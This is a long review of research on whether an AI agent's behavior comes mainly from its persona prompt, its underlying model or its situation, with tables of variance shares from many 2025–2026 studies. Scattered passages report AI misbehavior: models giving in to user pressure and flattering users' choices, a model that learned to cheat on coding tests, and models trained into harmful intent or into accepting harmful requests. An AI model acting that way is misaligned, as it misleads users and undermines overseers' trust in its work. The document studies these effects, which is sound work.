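Four agents per group are too few to establish that the persona matters more than the model. Even if the personas and models were random samples from normal distributions, a standard test at the 5% level could rule out equal spread only if one variance were about 15 times the other. For length, the persona's variance is only 4 times the model's. Both are clearly larger than the variance for the rules, by a factor of about 80 for the persona and 20 for the model. The samples also weren't random, because the researchers wrote the personas for contrast but took the models as their developers had made them.

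The experiment also had only one agent per setting. Two identical agents on a live site would see different posts and behave somewhat differently, and without duplicates the researchers couldn't measure by how much. Their tables give a rough idea. The control and the four agents with altered rules all used Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default persona, and each averaged between 66 and 93 words, so chance is unlikely to explain Oracle's average of 9 or Explainer's 261.

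The same five agents joined anywhere from 4 to 11 communities. Some of that spread may be chance, so the order of the layers on this measure is much less certain. An agent that writes more also has more opportunities to join a new community, and the paper doesn't report how many posts and comments each agent made.

No agent combined a new persona with a new model, so the data can't show how the two interact. All four personas ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the four other models all ran with the default persona. There is good reason to expect a large interaction. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 124 more words than the control. If the effects simply added up, Oracle on Opus would average 133 words, which is implausible for an agent told that one sentence beats a paragraph.

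Suppose instead that Oracle's persona held every model to about nine words per reply. It would then shorten replies by 83 words on Gemini and 207 on Opus, and the choice of model would hardly affect their length. Wilson and colleagues propose a larger crossed study that could detect such interactions between persona and model.

The message that woke the agents also differed between groups. Control and persona agents were told to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", rules agents were told to follow AGENTS.md, and model agents were told only to engage with the platform. The personas might have had a smaller effect without this regular prompting. Comparing the control with the model or rules agents would also mix the effect of the message with that of the model or rules, so the variances above exclude the control.

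### Personas across seven models

*Stable Personas* tested each of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, with each of three personas and with no persona. It used short conversations instead of a live site. The personas described an adult with high, moderate or low levels of the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), such as distraction and restlessness. The researchers wrote each persona in three forms (ordinary prose, a paraphrase and a set of ratings out of seven) and ran every combination 50 times, which produced 3,473 usable conversations.

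In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the description using the observer's version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona. To check these ratings, five psychologists scored 20 of the descriptions, and their average scores agreed closely with the models' (reliability coefficient 0.95).

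Self-reported scores averaged 1.2 with the low persona, 18.5 with the moderate one and 29.0 with the high one. The researchers divided the variance as follows.

| Source | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Form of the prompt | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

This is the strongest numerical support for the persona view, although the personas name the same symptoms that the questionnaire measures. The form of the prompt made almost no difference, so the result doesn't depend on one wording.

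Despite the model's 0.3%, the seven models differed when they had no persona, with average self-reports ranging from 7.9 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 17.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simple calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts the model's share of the variance in these conversations at about half. With the low persona, all seven models averaged between 0.0 and 2.3. The clear description overrode most of the differences between them, and Oracle's might do the same on Moltbook.

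The researchers' statistical analysis has no term for an interaction between persona and model, so any such interaction falls into the residual. The 28 published averages, one for each model in each condition, allow a rough estimate of its size. The persona accounts for 95.7% of the variation among these averages, the interaction for 3.7% and the model for 0.6%, so the interaction is about six times the model's own share. As an example of the interaction, GPT OSS 120B reported more symptoms than any other model with the moderate persona, but slightly fewer than average with the high one.

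Self-reports are also an imperfect guide to behavior. Models without a persona gave themselves an average score of 14.7, but observers who read the models' workday descriptions gave them 2.2. A model's answers about its attention span may therefore have little to do with how it writes.

### How personas fade

The gap between self-report and behavior widened in longer conversations. *Stable Personas* reports a second experiment, with 1,370 conversations of 18 turns with a neutral partner, which measured the persona at turns 6, 12 and 18. The models' descriptions of themselves as distracted and restless hardly changed, but observer ratings of those traits in their writing fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one.

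How quickly the persona faded depended on the model. With the high persona, the observer rating fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 but only 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The two models were 2.2 points apart at turn 6 and 6.4 apart at turn 18. A short test of this persona would therefore have understated how much the choice of model matters later in a conversation.

Part of the decline could have come from the method. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the symptoms less chance to appear. The raters also read all the text up to each checkpoint and may have judged longer passages differently.

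A follow-up with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, weakens both explanations. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had judges rate only the latest four messages and told the conversation partner to keep to lectures, group work and homework. The persona was a student with ADHD. Without reminders, the persona's observed expression fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 turns.

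The researchers also tried to stop the decline. Repeating the full persona text during the conversation slowed it by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. A third method used a separate model to find which symptoms had faded and write an instruction about them. This slowed the decline by 87%, but the instructions drew on the same questionnaire items that the judges scored, so the method may have improved the score more than the portrayal.

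These results probably matter for OpenClaw agents too. OpenClaw resends SOUL.md on every turn as part of the system prompt, but the student persona was also in the system prompt and still faded. The reminders that helped appeared next to the latest messages. A shop that wants its refund agent to stay warm through a long dispute may need to put the persona there as well as in SOUL.md.

The Moltbook agents received this kind of support. The message that woke the persona agents referred to SOUL.md every time, much like the short reminder that Leins and colleagues tested, and the default AGENTS.md included an instruction for every agent to read SOUL.md at the start of a session. An agent in one long conversation with a customer would get no such prompting, so the Moltbook results may overstate how strongly a persona affects such an agent.

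### Political stance and pressure from users

A persona could also change an agent's usual position without changing how it responds to other people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to suit the user.

The researchers wrote 450 short news events, each with evidence for both the left and the right in US politics, and asked models to comment on them in up to 200 words. The prompt could include a description of the user's political identity, an opinion from the user, both or neither. Five models also ran with a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. Three other models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

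The table gives the researchers' eta squared values for each model's stance scores, with all the interactions added together.

| Model | Assigned persona | User's identity | User's opinion | Interactions | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.9% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 58.2% |
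| o4-mini | 11.2% | 14.5% | 6.9% | 5.4% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 3.6% | 66.4% |

The assigned persona was the largest factor for three models, and the user's identity was larger for the other two. These shares are much lower than the 92.3% for ADHD self-reports, partly because the news events varied. Fu and colleagues attribute the large residual to differences between items. Without the residual, the persona accounts for 29% to 64% of the variation that the experimental factors explain.

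The researchers then measured how far users could move each model's score. They compared the score when the model knew something about the user with the score when it knew nothing, and took the size of the change regardless of direction. The persona explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variation in these changes. Suppose a left-wing persona moves a model's usual score from −1 to −5. A conservative user who would have moved the model 4 points to the right without the persona would still move it about 4 points, from −5 to −1.

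The 24.9% and the 1.3% come from different comparisons. The analysis of stance compares three personas with one another, while the analysis of changes compares having a persona with having none. Ignoring direction could also hide the effect of a persona that resists users on one side and gives way to users on the other.

The interactions in the stance scores test this more directly, because they would be large if some personas resisted particular users more than others. The interaction between persona and user identity was at most 4.2%, and the one between persona and user opinion was at most 0.6%. Both analyses therefore suggest that the effects of persona and user are mostly additive. The exact sizes are less certain, because the judges' scores correlated only 0.63 with human ratings in a check of 100 comments.

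So a brisk persona might reduce a shop's refunds overall but leave angry customers with the same advantage over calm ones. But the political personas described a set of views and did not tell the model to stand firm when users disagreed. If personas mainly change the conduct they describe, one that told the agent to treat angry and calm customers alike might reduce that advantage more.

### From style to actions

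Most of the evidence for the persona view concerns what agents write, such as the length of a post or the stance of a comment, but an operator may care more about what agents do. A persona can have a large effect on actions too. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changing the persona while keeping the task story fixed moved a model's success rate from 0% to 100%.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) found no clear difference in the range of activities that agents took up when their persona was removed. Five Claude Code agents spent 30 hours on a virtual island without a SOUL.md and with a simplified system prompt. The comparison is small, and the agents may still have differed in how often or how well they did each activity. Removing a persona is also a weaker test than replacing it with an opposite one, since the model's trained character remains.

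Studies that observed existing Moltbook agents without changing their settings also found weak links between persona and behavior. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly. The match weakened as the agents interacted more, which is at least consistent with the fading in the ADHD conversations. *Form Without Function* (2026) concluded that "identities rarely predict behavior" on the site.

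*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook agents changed little in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. Wilson and colleagues describe this kind of inertia as mainly an effect of SOUL.md. But the Moltbook study attributes it to the "underlying model or initial prompt", and observation alone can't separate their effects, because an agent normally keeps the same model and prompt.

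The observational results are compatible with large effects in experiments, because an agent's declared persona may differ from the text in its SOUL.md, and many agents may have similar personas. *Form Without Function* reports that identities on Moltbook were much alike and attributes this to the models. When personas hardly differ, they can explain little of the variation among agents, as in the marketplace where every shop used the brisk persona.

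## The case that the model matters most

A persona file is short, and an agent faces many decisions that its persona doesn't cover. From "You are warm and patient", the refund agent can work out how to address the customer with the cracked kettle lid, but not what to do when the customer keeps insisting on a delivery date that the order record contradicts. Those who think the model matters most expect the model to settle such cases from habits its developer trained into it, in much the same way under any persona. This would help explain why agents on Moltbook seem so alike although different people set them up.

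If the model matters most, agents that share a model should behave alike even with different personas, and agents that share a persona should behave differently on different models. Testing this requires combining several personas with several models, which Wilson and colleagues did not do in their thirteen-agent experiment.

### A social network with several models

For *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), Roytburg and Ippolito built a simulated social network for agents and ran it 214 times. They used five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Magistral-Small, GLM-4-32B and Gemma-4-31B. Each persona consisted of a real Moltbook agent's name, its description of itself and up to five of its earlier posts, placed in the system prompt.

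Each run used two, three or four models, with ten agents on each. The researchers rotated the pairings of personas and models between runs, so a persona that ran on Qwen in one run might run on gpt-oss in the next. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step, about 30% of the agents saw a selection of posts and could comment on one or write a new one. The researchers didn't identify any agent's model in the prompts.

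The outcome was how many comments an agent received from others per post. Some models post much more than others, so the software temporarily stopped a model's agents from posting when they exceeded their equal share by more than five percentage points.

Agents on gpt-oss received the most comments in 94% of the two- and three-model runs that included them. Running on Magistral reduced how many comments agents received. The same persona received 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral.

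| Share of variance in comments per post | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Model, cross-validated | 6.7% | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| Persona, cross-validated | 6.8% | 2.5% | −7.0% |

The first two rows give shares of variance for the levels tested, as eta squared does. They overstate the persona's share, because an analysis with 43 personas can fit more chance differences than one with five models. By a simple calculation, 43 personas with no effect at all would account for about 5% of the variance in the four-model runs, nearly all of the 5.6% attributed to persona.

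To correct for this, the researchers used cross-validation. They fitted the analysis to four fifths of the results and used it to predict the remaining fifth, comparing each agent only with others in its run. A negative share means the predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The model and the persona have equal shares when two models are included, but as more models are added, the persona's share disappears and the model's grows.

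### What lies behind the growing share

Part of the growth comes from which models were grouped together. The two extremes, gpt-oss and Magistral, appeared together in one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios, but in all 24 of the four-model runs. Those runs also used only two random draws of personas. In them, whether an agent ran on gpt-oss alone accounts for 28.8% of the variance, so the differences among the other three models add little.

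The attraction to gpt-oss posts also seems to have been stronger in runs with more models. Agents commented on these posts 48% more often than chance would predict in three-model runs and 93% more often in four-model runs. But a model's rank depended on which other models were in the run. Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 runs, none of which included Gemma. In 39 further runs with other sets of four models, all including Gemma, Gemma came last 30 times and attracted fewer comments on average than Magistral when both were present.

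Roytburg and Ippolito repeated the analysis without each model in turn to check whether one unusual model had produced the result. In three-model runs, the share attributed to an agent's own model falls from 15.6% to 9.3% without gpt-oss and rises to 18.8% without Magistral. They report that the choice of models accounts for more than the persona in every check (14.0–40.8%, compared with 6.8–14.2%). However, the figure for the models includes the effect of the other models in the run. If only the agent's own model is counted, the persona has the larger share in three of the ten checks. The difference is largest in two-model runs without GLM-4, where the persona accounts for 13.3% and the agent's own model for 2.3%. Chance inflates the persona's figure by about five points in a sample of that size, which is too little to explain the difference.

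### From popularity back to behavior

Comments on an agent's posts come from other agents, so the agent's own behavior affects them only through what it writes. The researchers confirmed this by predicting engagement from the length and style of an agent's posts, its model and its persona, which together explained 26% of the variance. Leaving out the model reduced this by 0.1 percentage points, and leaving out the persona reduced it by 0.8.

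This suggests that an operator could change the outcome without changing the model, though the model still matters because it produces the length and style. In the four-model runs, adjusting for length removes about half of gpt-oss's advantage, and Oracle's SOUL.md shows that a persona can control length directly. The personas in this study mostly described an agent's interests and gave examples of its posts, so they were a weaker test of what a persona can do than the four that Wilson and colleagues wrote for contrast.

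Dividing comments by posts also removes the effect of how often an agent posts, which personas influence. If the outcome is total comments, the persona accounts for more than the model in two-model runs. The results also depend on the limit on posting. When the researchers switched it off in a set of test runs, GLM-4's agents wrote 74% to 83% of all posts, and in the three-model test gpt-oss went from being the most attractive model to receiving fewer comments than expected by chance.

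The texts themselves are more direct evidence of behavior. Roytburg and Ippolito trained a classifier on the words and letter patterns in 145,090 posts and comments. It identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time when the persona wasn't in its training data. It identified the persona only 33% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a random guess would be right 20% of the time for the model and 2.3% for the persona. The gap also closed when the researchers combined all of an agent's posts, with three general methods identifying the model 72% to 80% of the time and the persona 73% to 83%.

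A fourth method that captured only writing style still identified the model 76% of the time but the persona only 22%. Style mainly reflected the model, while topics mainly reflected the persona. GLM-4's agents favored phrases like "resonates deeply", whereas Gemma's wrote "stop trying". This is almost the opposite of the idea that the persona supplies the voice, probably because these personas described the agents' interests at length but included little about how they should write.

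### How far models yield to pressure

Judgment is more central to this view than style. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions, then pressed them three times to accept a particular answer. The questions ranged from simple facts and logic puzzles to politics and personal decisions. The models ran without a system prompt or extended reasoning. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model that did not agree at first ended up endorsing the user's answer.

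| What the user pressed for | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One side of a contested policy | Grok-4.3, 0.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51.4% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 5, 0% | Gemini 3 Flash, 35.6% |
| Approval of a personal choice | Grok-4.3, 38.6% | Gemini 3 Flash, 99.5% |

The 51-point gap on policy is large enough to matter when choosing a model for an agent that deals with insistent people. The researchers attribute such gaps to training. Developers train models to be truthful and politically neutral, with varying success, but agreeing with someone's personal choice breaks neither norm.

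The models hardly differed on simple facts, which they gave up in only 1.3% of conversations overall. The type of question mattered more than the model. The full statistical analysis had a fit of 0.523, which fell by 0.485 when question type was removed and by 0.139 when the model was removed. These figures overlap because each includes the interaction between model and question type. The interaction is clear in Claude Sonnet 5, which never invented an unknowable figure but approved 44% of personal choices.

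With reasoning at its maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 approved only 25% of personal choices, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90%. Two studies of the same model may therefore find different dispositions if they use different reasoning settings, so a model's name doesn't fully describe the model layer.

The study tested models without personas, so it can't show whether the gaps would remain if the models had one. Fu and colleagues found that a political persona barely changes how far users can move a model, which suggests that the gaps might remain. Evidence on moral judgments suggests that they might not. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had 15 models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing different personas. The models differed more than tenfold in how consistently they answered under one persona, and Claude models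 were the most consistent. They differed much less in how far their answers moved from one persona to another, and the size of that movement didn't depend on the model family.

Personas therefore changed the moral answers of all these models by roughly similar amounts, which is evidence against the claim that a model's judgments persist under any persona. But as with the ADHD self-reports, an agent's answers to a questionnaire may differ from what it does.

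### The same advice in different voices

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, studied advice, which is closer to what agents do in practice. They built seventeen characters with the same model, tools and memory settings, so that only the persona differed. All of them answered factual questions correctly, though a character described as a physics student added a detail about computer arithmetic that the others left out.

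The researchers then compared a skeptical character with a warm, earnest one. Asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, both said to find out whether the friend wanted feedback or validation, to start with what works and to offer specific notes. Asked about a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly identical wording. Across the two questions, the researchers list 14 pieces of advice. The characters shared eight, the skeptic alone gave four and the earnest character alone gave two.

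Brennan and Cheong conclude that the model determines the main advice, while the persona shapes the details. Those details can still matter, since only the skeptic advised the user to document the evidence and take it to a manager, and a user who followed that advice would act quite differently. The evidence for this conclusion is limited because they asked each character each question only once, within a single long conversation.

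A larger problem is that all the characters ran on the same model. The shared advice might be specific to that model, or it might be what any capable model would give. In the second case, the advice would still come from training and persist under different personas, but the model's variance component would be zero because the models would not differ. So the model can be the source of a judgment even when it explains none of the variation among agents. It would also be a mistake to dismiss the model's influence because *Stable Personas* found almost no overall difference between models. That result covers the trait that its personas described, and models may differ more on traits the personas left open.

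A second project by Brennan and Cheong shows how a persona might affect more of an agent's behavior. They were designing an archive search tool with several personas and realized that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably search in the same way. They replaced such characters with personas that had explicit search instructions, such as giving less weight to documents with a single author. They propose to measure a persona's effect by comparing the documents that each persona retrieves. But these instructions are close to rules, so any difference might come from them rather than from the character.

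### The character a model starts with

A model brings both abilities, such as solving a puzzle, and dispositions to an agent. Marks and colleagues explain the dispositions as traits of the Assistant, the character that post-training refines. In their account, each example conversation used in post-training is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so a model that learns to give a certain answer also becomes more likely to do other things that a character who gave that answer would do.

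This would explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect did not appear when the training examples included a request for insecure code, presumably because writing flawed code on request isn't a sign of malice. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds also answered that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late nineteenth century.

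When Marks and colleagues posted the article on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that their account could also have explained the opposite results. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so the account would also have fitted a model that learned to write such code and stayed friendly. The reply was that the flaws in the training examples were inserted for no apparent reason, which is unusual for a well-meaning programmer. The reader still disagreed about the code but accepted that the bird names were harder to dismiss, and asked for predictions made before the results were known.

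Measurements inside models give the account some independent support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played hundreds of roles. In one, Gemma 2 27B, the main ways the roles differed were nearly identical before and after post-training. The range of characters therefore seems to come largely from the earlier training, in which a model has to predict what many different people would say. Post-training moves the model to one part of that range but "only loosely tethers" it there, according to the paper.

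The account fits both the persona view and the model view. If the model is only loosely tethered to the Assistant, a persona prompt can pull the agent toward another character. But *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls the Assistant "a privileged persona", and some of it may remain when a prompt asks for someone else.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the model matters most. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. The researchers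 call one possible explanation "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in every character the model produces. They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behavior or whether the model also has goals of its own.

### Defaults that persist under other prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this idea testable by proposing that a model has one default persona, which influences its behavior in every context, and local personas that particular prompts call up. In their first experiment, they further trained the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt. They then tested the original and retrained models with no system prompt, with a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and with one telling it to accept them.

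| Harmful requests accepted | No prompt | Told to refuse | Told to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Retrained model | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

Either prompt reduced the difference between the models from 100 percentage points to about 25. The retrained model still accepted about a quarter of the requests when told to refuse, and the original still refused about a quarter when told to accept. Across the six rates, the prompt accounts for 50% of the variation, the model for 33% and their interaction for 17%. These shares would not apply to ordinary agents, because the models and prompts were extremes and the prompts were closer to rules than to personas. But the results do show that a model's default can persist even when a prompt contradicts it.

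In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They trained 120 versions of two small models, combining 15 system prompts with four habits, such as mentioning goblins or praising incorrect answers. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The farther a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

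The researchers also changed the distance deliberately by training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the playful prompt. The first step eliminated a gap of 18.5 percentage points between how often the model cheated under that prompt and how often it cheated under others. This is better evidence than the correlations alone, whose strength varied from habit to habit.

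OpenAI encountered the same kind of spread in ChatGPT, where a habit that began with a persona became part of the model. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality but still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, so OpenAI added a rule to its programming agent's instructions to suppress the mentions.

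### Model and persona as separate sources

A tester can still combine any model with any persona prompt and estimate a separate component for each. But these components don't separate the model from its character. The model component includes differences between the models' default characters, to the extent that those differences persist under the study's prompts. The persona component reflects how far the prompts move agents, on average, from their default behavior.

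The effect of a persona should often depend on the model, since a warm persona makes less difference to a model that is already lenient. Roytburg and Ippolito added the effects of model and persona together without estimating an interaction, so they counted any variation from it as unexplained. A later analysis could separate that variation because they rotated the pairings of model and persona.

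Even a single model's default character can vary. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay on the persona selection account, describes post-training as producing a range of possible Assistants, with the conversation so far helping determine which one appears. Two runs of the same model with no persona may then behave differently because the conversations brought out different versions of the default character.

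## The case that the situation matters most

If a conversation can bring out different versions of the same model's default character, an agent's circumstances may affect its behavior more than its model or persona does. Most of the text an agent reads also comes from its circumstances. A refund agent's persona may be two sentences long, while its input can include a page of complaints, an order record and notes on earlier disputes. Psychologists argued for decades about whether circumstances matter more than character in people, and some used generalizability theory to study the question.

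### The dispute about people

Personality psychologists traditionally explained behavior by traits, such as honesty or sociability, that a person carries from one situation to the next. In 1968 Walter Mischel attacked this view in *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed studies that measured the same people in different situations and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Critics known as situationists held that behavior depends mainly on the situation. According to Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, they attributed most differences among people in the same situation to measurement error.

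*The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, sets out the central step in the argument that situations matter most: personality measures predict behavior poorly, so situations must matter more. This doesn't follow, because whatever traits leave unexplained could also come from chance or from people reacting differently to the same situation.

In the 1960s the psychologists Endler and Hunt separated these sources by applying Cronbach's analysis of test questions to situations. They asked people how anxious they would feel when, for example, giving a speech to a large group or receiving a summons from the police. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (2016) reviews their results across 22 samples, along with those of later studies.

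| What the study measured | Persons | Situations | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations (Endler and Hunt) | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety around each member of a therapy group | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Five personality traits in various situations | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
| How supportive someone finds each friend or relative | 27% | 7% | 62% |
| Score in a video game with different teammates | 63% | none found | 35% |

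In Endler and Hunt's data, situations explained slightly less of the variance than persons did. The interaction between person and situation explained more than both together, since different people dread different things, such as speeches or the police. The shares also depend on the behavior being measured. Skill at the video game carried over from one teammate to the next, while judgments of support depended mostly on who was judging whom.

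A test can measure people reliably even when differences between them account for little of its variance. *Trait and other sources of variance in the S-R inventory of anxiousness* (1975) points out that Endler and Hunt's questionnaire had a reliability of 0.95 although persons accounted for only 5% of its variance. Both figures can be right because a situation that frightens everyone equally doesn't change how people rank, and averaging over many situations shrinks the interaction between person and situation. With the review's figures, and ignoring other sources of error, the generalizability coefficient would be 8/(8 + 17) = 0.32 for a comparison in one situation and 8/(8 + 17/20) = 0.90 for an average over twenty.

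Numbers close to these eventually reconciled the two sides. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) describes studies in which people rated their own behavior several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person varied more from one occasion to another than people differed from each other on average. Yet each person's average in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but the center of the distribution hardly moves from week to week. So the situationists were right about single acts and the trait psychologists about averages. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites later studies that fit this view, in which differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behavior.

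### Where the comparison with agents fails

Researchers who study agents have to decide what counts as the person, which is obvious in a study of people. They could choose the model, the persona prompt or the two together. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) instead defines the person as a pattern of activity inside the model that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Whatever researchers leave out of the person becomes part of the situation. Memory is the hardest part to classify, because psychologists count memories as part of the person, but an agent's memories are in files that an operator can delete or copy to another agent.

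Agents may also respond to situations more uniformly than people do. People react differently to a police summons partly because they have led different lives, whereas agents that share a model have the same training. A change of situation could then shift all the agents' behavior in the same direction, producing a large main effect of situation and a smaller interaction between individual and situation than in people.

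*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) compared people simulated from fixed personas with Reddit users who had posted in several communities. Each simulated person showed almost the same personality traits everywhere, while the real users' traits varied far more. The data come from an earlier study, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), which attributed 72% to 74% of the variance to differences within each user. That share includes noise, and two methods of scoring the same trait in the same posts had an average correlation of only 0.06, so some of the gap between simulated and real users may be measurement error.

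Agents are easier to test than people in one way, because researchers can give exact copies of an agent two versions of a task and compare what the copies do. A person who solves one puzzle remembers it while solving the next.

### Three stories with the same decisions

Wang, Lester and Srivastava ran such a comparison in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, using three text games they wrote with the same structure but different stories. The agent plays a student investigating a disease outbreak on an island, a support engineer tracing a computer fault, or a detective solving a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

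Each game has four stages. In the disease story, for example, the agent works out the type of disease, the exact disease, its source and the treatment. At every turn it chooses from a menu of four kinds of action: reading a document, talking to a character, running a test or moving to another location. It can use each source only once per stage. Between stages, the software clears everything from the agent's context except its last answer.

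The ten personas describe ways of learning, such as a "careful, systematic" approach or a quick, intuitive one. Each description runs to about 80 words and stays the same in every story. The researchers ran all ten on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, with seven scenarios per story and three runs of each, or 1,890 sessions in total. The table averages the published figures for the three models. The remaining actions were moves.

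| Share of actions | Disease outbreak | Computer fault | Diamond theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 24% | 58% | 40% |
| Talking | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| Testing | 4% | 6% | 16% |

All three models read most in the computer story, talked most in the disease story and tested most in the theft story. For these actions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variance as the persona. The persona explained more variance than the story only for how often Llama moved between locations (25% versus 21%).

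This seems to contradict Harry and Feng, whose simulated people barely changed with the situation. But Harry and Feng measured personality traits, which a persona describes directly. Wang and colleagues measured actions, and by their own classification five of the ten personas don't imply any particular kind of action, so those five were unlikely to affect the actions as much as the story did.

The agent's role also changes with the story. Telling an agent that it is a detective describes who it is, so some of the story's effect could come from the persona prompt. Separating the two effects would require pairing roles with different stories, for example by having a detective investigate a computer fault. Small differences in the games' contents are less of a concern. The computer story has five characters instead of seven, but agents talked almost twice as often in the disease story as in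 the theft story, and both of those have seven.

The researchers attribute the pattern to the models' training text, in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. To test this, they wrote a fourth game, about a kitchen inspector, and predicted that agents would talk more than average because kitchens depend on teamwork. Talking made up 21% of GPT-4o's actions, compared with an average of 18% in the other three games. The prediction was correct, but it specified only the direction of the difference, not its size. In another test, the researchers replaced the names of the actions with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA. The differences between games didn't shrink, so they don't depend on words like "read" and "talk" in the menu.

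Alternatively, agents may do what works best in each story. In the computer story, sessions with more reading succeeded more often for all three models. In the disease story, however, sessions with more talking succeeded more often with Llama and less often with GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that these habits usually hurt performance, but the correlations only weakly support this, partly because an agent that is already stuck may talk more.

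GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and gpt-oss-120b from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication on current models. The situation probably still has large effects, since Yang and colleagues found that whether 2026 models gave in to pressure depended more on the type of question than on the choice of model. But they tested models without personas, so whether the story still matters more than the persona is unknown.

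### What carries over to a new story

Within a single story, personas left recognizable patterns. A classifier that used 16 measures of behavior identified the right persona 31.9% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one story and tested it on another, its accuracy fell to 10.4%.

That result overstates how much of the persona's effect was lost. In four of the six pairings of stories, the classifier labeled at least 71% of the sessions as the same persona, a sociable one who prefers to learn through conversation, apparently because the new story's effect on behavior resembled that persona's. The researchers' other measure avoids this problem by checking whether each persona differs from its story's average in the same way in every story. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, the sociable persona averaged 0.44 across the models, and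 five of the ten personas scored above zero with every model.

Consistency also depended on the model. A confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 with Llama and −0.15 with gpt-oss-120b. This is a three-way interaction between persona, story and model.

Personas carried over best when they consistently favored an action that was available in every game. To test whether the wording was responsible, the researchers rewrote GPT-4o's sociable persona, changing "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The persona's consistency across stories fell by 95%, from 0.22 to 0.01.

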